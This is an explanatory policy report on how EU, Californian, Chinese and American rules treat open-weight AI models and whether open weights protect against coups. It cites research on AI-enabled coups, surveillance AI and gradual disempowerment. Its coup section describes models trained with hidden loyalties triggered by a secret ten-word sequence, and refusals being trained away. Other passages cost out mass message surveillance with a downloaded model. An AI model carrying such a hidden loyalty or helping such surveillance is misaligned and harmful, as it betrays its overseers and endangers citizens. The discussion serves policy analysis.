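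The largest Chinese models released by October 2026 had used about 2 × 10^25 operations in training, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's. The same model could therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models and avoid California's, because California's threshold measures training computation and not how dangerous the model is.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no threshold. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amazon, which makes the highest-scoring American open-weight model, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

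China's rules apply mainly to services offered to the public inside the country. Under measures that took effect in 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since 2025, companies have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the government, though not to the public. Officials also control some disclosures. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency is speeding up new safety standards for developers.

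| Rules | Who has the strictest duties | Main duties | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Exempt from some duties, but only below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state | No special exemption |
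| Chinese service rules | Companies offering AI services to the public in China | Pass a security assessment, register, report incidents to the authorities | Do not cover hosts abroad; draft export rules would add a licence |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor | No distinction |

### Who answers for a copy

None of these rules fully settles who is responsible once people have copied the weights abroad. Suppose a gang downloads Kimi K3, has a programmer in another country train away its refusals, and uses the model to attack a clinic in Lyon. The gang has committed a crime under French law, but the French police have to find its members and bring them to France.

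The programmer may have no duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally counts as its new developer only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, that is about 6.7 × 10^24, more than the Swiss used to train the larger Apertus model from scratch. Training away refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the programmer could publish the altered model without having to test it first.

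If the gang rented the model from a hosting company, the host could close the gang's account and give its records to the police. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on developers, so a company that only hosts Kimi has few of them. However, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties.

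If Moonshot had released Kimi without the required tests, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but Moonshot could take down only its own copy of the weights. Moonshot might also refuse to pay a fine, and the Commission would find it hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. Mistral and Meta could not ignore a fine so easily. The law is therefore easier to enforce against developers with large businesses in Europe, even though the danger from a copied model does not depend on where its developer earns money.

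American and Chinese law would not help the clinic much either. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or report what SB 53 requires, but the law doesn't make the developer pay for harm done with a copy of its model. The clinic could sue for negligence, but it would have to convince a court that the developer was responsible even though a stranger had removed the safeguards and someone else had committed the crime. Moonshot answers to the Chinese government, which has more power over the company's next release than over copies already in France.

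Responsibility is clearer when a model causes harm through an ordinary mistake. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI. If a company sold hospitals a program built on Kimi and a defect in the program injured a patient, the patient could claim compensation from that company, even if the defect originated in Moonshot's weights. If a hospital had downloaded and installed Kimi without a supplier, it would probably have to face the patient's claim alone.

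## Whether open weights protect against a seizure of political power

A patient who sues over a defective program relies on courts whose orders the police will enforce. A group that had seized the state could ignore those courts. Open weights would make some ways of seizing power harder, but they would also let a ruler use AI without asking any developer for help.

### How AI could replace cooperation

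Rulers need many people to obey them. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, with tanks and the head of the secret police on their side. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, intelligence officers and officials, a small group or even one person could stage a coup without winning over many supporters. This could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

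1. **AI systems loyal to a leader.** A head of state or a general replaces staff with systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says.
2. **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve him. The model passes its tests, the army installs it, and it later acts on his behalf.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people at a developer or in government keep the strongest abilities, for example in hacking, strategy or weapons design, to themselves.

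A complete replacement of this kind would require far more capable AI than today's, and machines that can use force in place of soldiers. Surveillance requires much less, because current models can already read and sort messages.

### What publishing the weights changes

Open weights protect against a seizure of power mainly by making it harder for one group to have exclusive access to capable AI. If anyone can download a model that is four to eight months behind the best one, so can a parliament, a court or a newspaper. But a coup might take only a few days, so a model that catches up four months later would come too late. The opposition would have to resist with the models it had already downloaded. It would probably have far fewer chips than the plotters, so it could run far fewer copies. It also couldn't know how far ahead a secret model was.

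Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several parties. Publishing the weights would do this, but it would also give the model to anyone plotting to seize power. A developer could instead give the courts and a parliamentary committee the same closed model that the president uses. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, though the committee would depend on the developer to keep the service running during a crisis.

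Open weights help people look for hidden loyalties in a model, but only as far as their inspection methods work. Suppose a developer trains a model to behave normally until it reads a particular sequence of ten words, and then to obey whoever wrote them. If the words come from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, so testers would almost certainly never find the right one by trying them one by one. With the weights, they could also study the model's internal calculations, but finding nothing would be little evidence that the model was safe unless their method reliably detected such loyalties.

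Narrow tests can miss even a bias that nobody has hidden. Kimi K2 Thinking's slant towards the Chinese Communist Party was much stronger in Chinese than in English, so testers who questioned the model only in English would have missed most of it.

Published weights still have advantages for inspectors, who can test the model for as long as they like without the developer noticing. An army can also check that the file on its machines is identical to the one the inspectors tested, whereas a closed developer could switch versions after the tests. However, a hidden loyalty in a popular base model could spread to the models that others build on it. Most new adapted models on Hugging Face in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The downloads give no evidence that Alibaba has hidden anything in Qwen, but if it had, some of those models might have inherited it.

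Open weights do nothing to stop a state from deploying systems that obey its leader. A general with his own copy of a model can train away its refusals, including any refusal to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to set rules against AI helping with coups and to build those rules into AI systems. A developer that keeps its weights closed can enforce the rules if it is willing and the government lets it, but no developer can enforce them on the general's copy.

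### An American company or president

Suppose the chief executive of an American AI lab with closed models wanted to take power. He has no army, so he would need either the government to install his models in important places or a secret model strong enough to make up for not having one. Open weights would help against the first plan, because if the military ran a published model on its own machines, nobody at the company could later alter it through an update or switch it off during a crisis. Open weights would help less against the second plan, especially if the secret model was also speeding up the company's research.

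Releasing a model's weights protects the country from a company's chief executive, but it could remove an obstacle for the president, who already commands the armed forces. If he wanted to use a closed model to spy on his opponents, he would need the developer's cooperation. Its executives could refuse, and its engineers could resign or warn the public. He might force them to comply, but that would take time and attract attention. With a downloaded model, he would need only a few technicians of his own.

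Both problems could also arise outside the United States. A French executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model for the French army, and a French president could download Kimi. The problems are more serious in the United States mainly because American companies have the strongest models and most of the chips.

### The Chinese party-state

In China, the Communist Party already holds power, so the danger is that AI will help it keep that power, or help one leader free himself from the rest of the party. Whether Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights makes little difference to this danger. If the model were closed, the security ministry could still buy it or order Moonshot to hand it over. Published weights let a Chinese citizen run a model that officials don't monitor, but they don't give her a police force or a network of cameras. The leader's rivals within the party could also download the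 model, but he might control the data centres.

Chinese police have used facial recognition, a narrower kind of AI, long enough for economists to study its effects. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of government purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020. In one purchase, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

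Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both, Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that they could predict partly from local weather, such as thunder and rain. They found a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

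They then tested whether the technology worked. They couldn't simply compare places with more and less of it, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, they measured how much unrest followed weather that usually makes unrest more likely:

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI stock

The AI stock here measures how far a police force's past purchases are above average, in standard deviations. The effect was 0.92 with average purchases and 0.69, or a quarter less, with purchases one standard deviation above average. It was reduced by about half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible for the reduction.

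Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early example of the change Davidson and colleagues fear, in which a government needs fewer people to keep control.

In two of the four versions of the study's main test, the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Police with better surveillance might also be better at keeping protests out of the news, although the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They studied cameras and facial recognition, and language models could have different effects.

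Many companies competed to sell this technology. The economists found 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition, and 1,095 of them had won at least one contract with the security authorities. This competition didn't protect protesters, because the police could buy from any of the suppliers.

### A small state with a downloaded model

A ruler who has no AI industry can now get a strong model without a contract. Suppose his country has five million adults who each write 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens, for a total of 7.5 billion tokens a day. An official who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 160,000 tokens in eight hours, so reading everything would take about 47,000 officials, any of whom might warn a friend whose name came up.

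In July, the cheapest host charged 18 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. At that price, the model could read the messages for about $1,350 a day, or less than $500,000 a year. The real cost would be higher because the model would also have to process instructions and write reports. The ruler would still need phone companies to hand over the messages and police to make arrests, but he would no longer need the 47,000 readers.

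This case counts against the view that open weights disperse power, because the properties that view relies on also help the ruler. The developer cannot recall his copy of the model. If one host refuses to serve him, he can look for another or use his own machines. He can also train away the model's refusals and teach it the local slang for a protest. He no longer depends on Washington or Beijing for the model, so power becomes more dispersed among countries, but it becomes more concentrated within his own.

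A president's opponents can download the same model he uses and have it write leaflets, translate news or protect their computers. That may help them a great deal, but they don't have access to everyone's messages, and they can't arrest him.

There is some evidence that governments like his want such tools. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company websites and the news. For the 100 largest economies, they counted how many deals the average country had made as a buyer:

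| Supplier | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more in total, partly because they are richer. To allow for such differences, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

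Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. This result narrowly misses the 5% significance level in its simplest version and barely meets it after an adjustment for each country's own trend. The countries that bought more during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the purchases caused the decline, because a government that wants more control might buy surveillance equipment and harass the opposition at the same time.

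Of these countries, five of the 23 that had imported less Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became established democracies, compared with one of the 21 that had imported more. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

The study covers products that companies sold and often installed, not downloaded models. It still suggests that keeping models closed would be a weak defence, because a ruler can usually find a willing seller. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had policies against some of these sales. The link between imports and declining elections was about as strong for American products as for Chinese ones, though less certain. But a seller can later stop providing updates or repairs, perhaps under pressure from its own government, and a ruler with a downloaded model doesn't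 have to worry about that.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) want regulations that allow facial recognition to spread around the world without helping autocracy. That is hard even for a product with a seller and a contract. With a published model, governments could mainly control the chips needed to run it. The median price of Chinese surveillance deals, where known, was $22.5 million. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, that would rent about 1,280 chips for a year, enough to run 40 copies of Kimi K3 using Hyperstack's setup. A cloud company could end such a rental, but it couldn't switch off chips that a ruler had bought and installed at home.

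### Losing influence without a coup

A state can also become less answerable to its citizens without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments provide schools and respect people's rights partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can give their people less attention.

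A strike shows how citizens could lose influence:

share of revenue lost = share of workers on strike × share of revenue that comes from people's work

If 80% of a government's revenue comes from people's work, a strike by a tenth of workers costs it 8% of its revenue while it lasts. If AI companies' profits provide most of the revenue and people's work only 10%, the same strike costs it 1%. The government could then wait much longer before making concessions.

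Elections might continue during this change. Politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would find those laws harder to understand or challenge. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments in this direction, because governments that keep people in charge of defence and administration could fall behind those that don't. A race to keep democracies ahead in AI would add to that pressure, even if the democracies won.

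The developer's country makes little difference to how much influence a worker loses. A Canadian accountant whose employer replaces her with Kimi is no better off than one whose employer chose Claude. But the country can affect who gets the money saved on wages. If Canadian companies pay to use an American developer's model, some of that money goes to the United States, and the Canadian government loses income tax. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, they keep more of it as profit, which the Canadian government can tax.

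The second arrangement is better for Canada's budget, but it also brings the country closer to being a rentier state, because the government can pay its bills without its citizens' work. Open weights could therefore make a government less dependent on both foreign companies and its own people. The government could share the profits with citizens, but they would have less power to make it do so.

This scenario is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, citizens would keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process if it does happen.

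### Courts, elections and divided armed forces

Many people would reply that a country's institutions matter far more than who holds the weights. A president who loses an election usually leaves because judges, officials and generals expect him to, and access to an open-weight model such as Kimi wouldn't change their minds. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil and has continued to tax its citizens.

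The export study offers some support for this reply. Mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest showed no consistent decline in the quality of their elections, unlike the autocracies and weak democracies that bought it. Institutions seem to have influenced how governments used the technology, though the comparison can't prove that. For a Norwegian, the strength of the courts may well matter more than whether the police use a Chinese, American or open-weight model.

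However, the institutions in the study were staffed by people, and the data end in 2021. A court order to release a prisoner depends on guards to carry it out, and it may have no effect if the guards are AI systems that obey only the interior minister. Institutions that have worked well for a century could fail even if nobody changes the constitution, because they have always relied on people who could refuse an illegal order.

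Dividing the armed forces among several commanders makes a coup harder because a plotter has to win over more than one of them. Using several AI systems would help in the same way, but only if they were really separate. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of planting a hidden loyalty in any one model, and the army, the navy and the police each use a different one. If his attempts are independent, his chance of controlling all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three services use versions of the same base model, and a loyalty planted in it survives their changes, his chance is one in 20.

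Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Open weights make this easier, because the three services could run models from Meta, Mistral and Google without relying on those companies to keep the models working. But separate models would offer little protection if the president chose the instructions for all of them. A law would have to give control of the systems to different people and require the systems to refuse orders that a court had ruled illegal. Parliament could enforce such a law more easily while the army still depends on human soldiers, who can refuse to help a president who breaks it.
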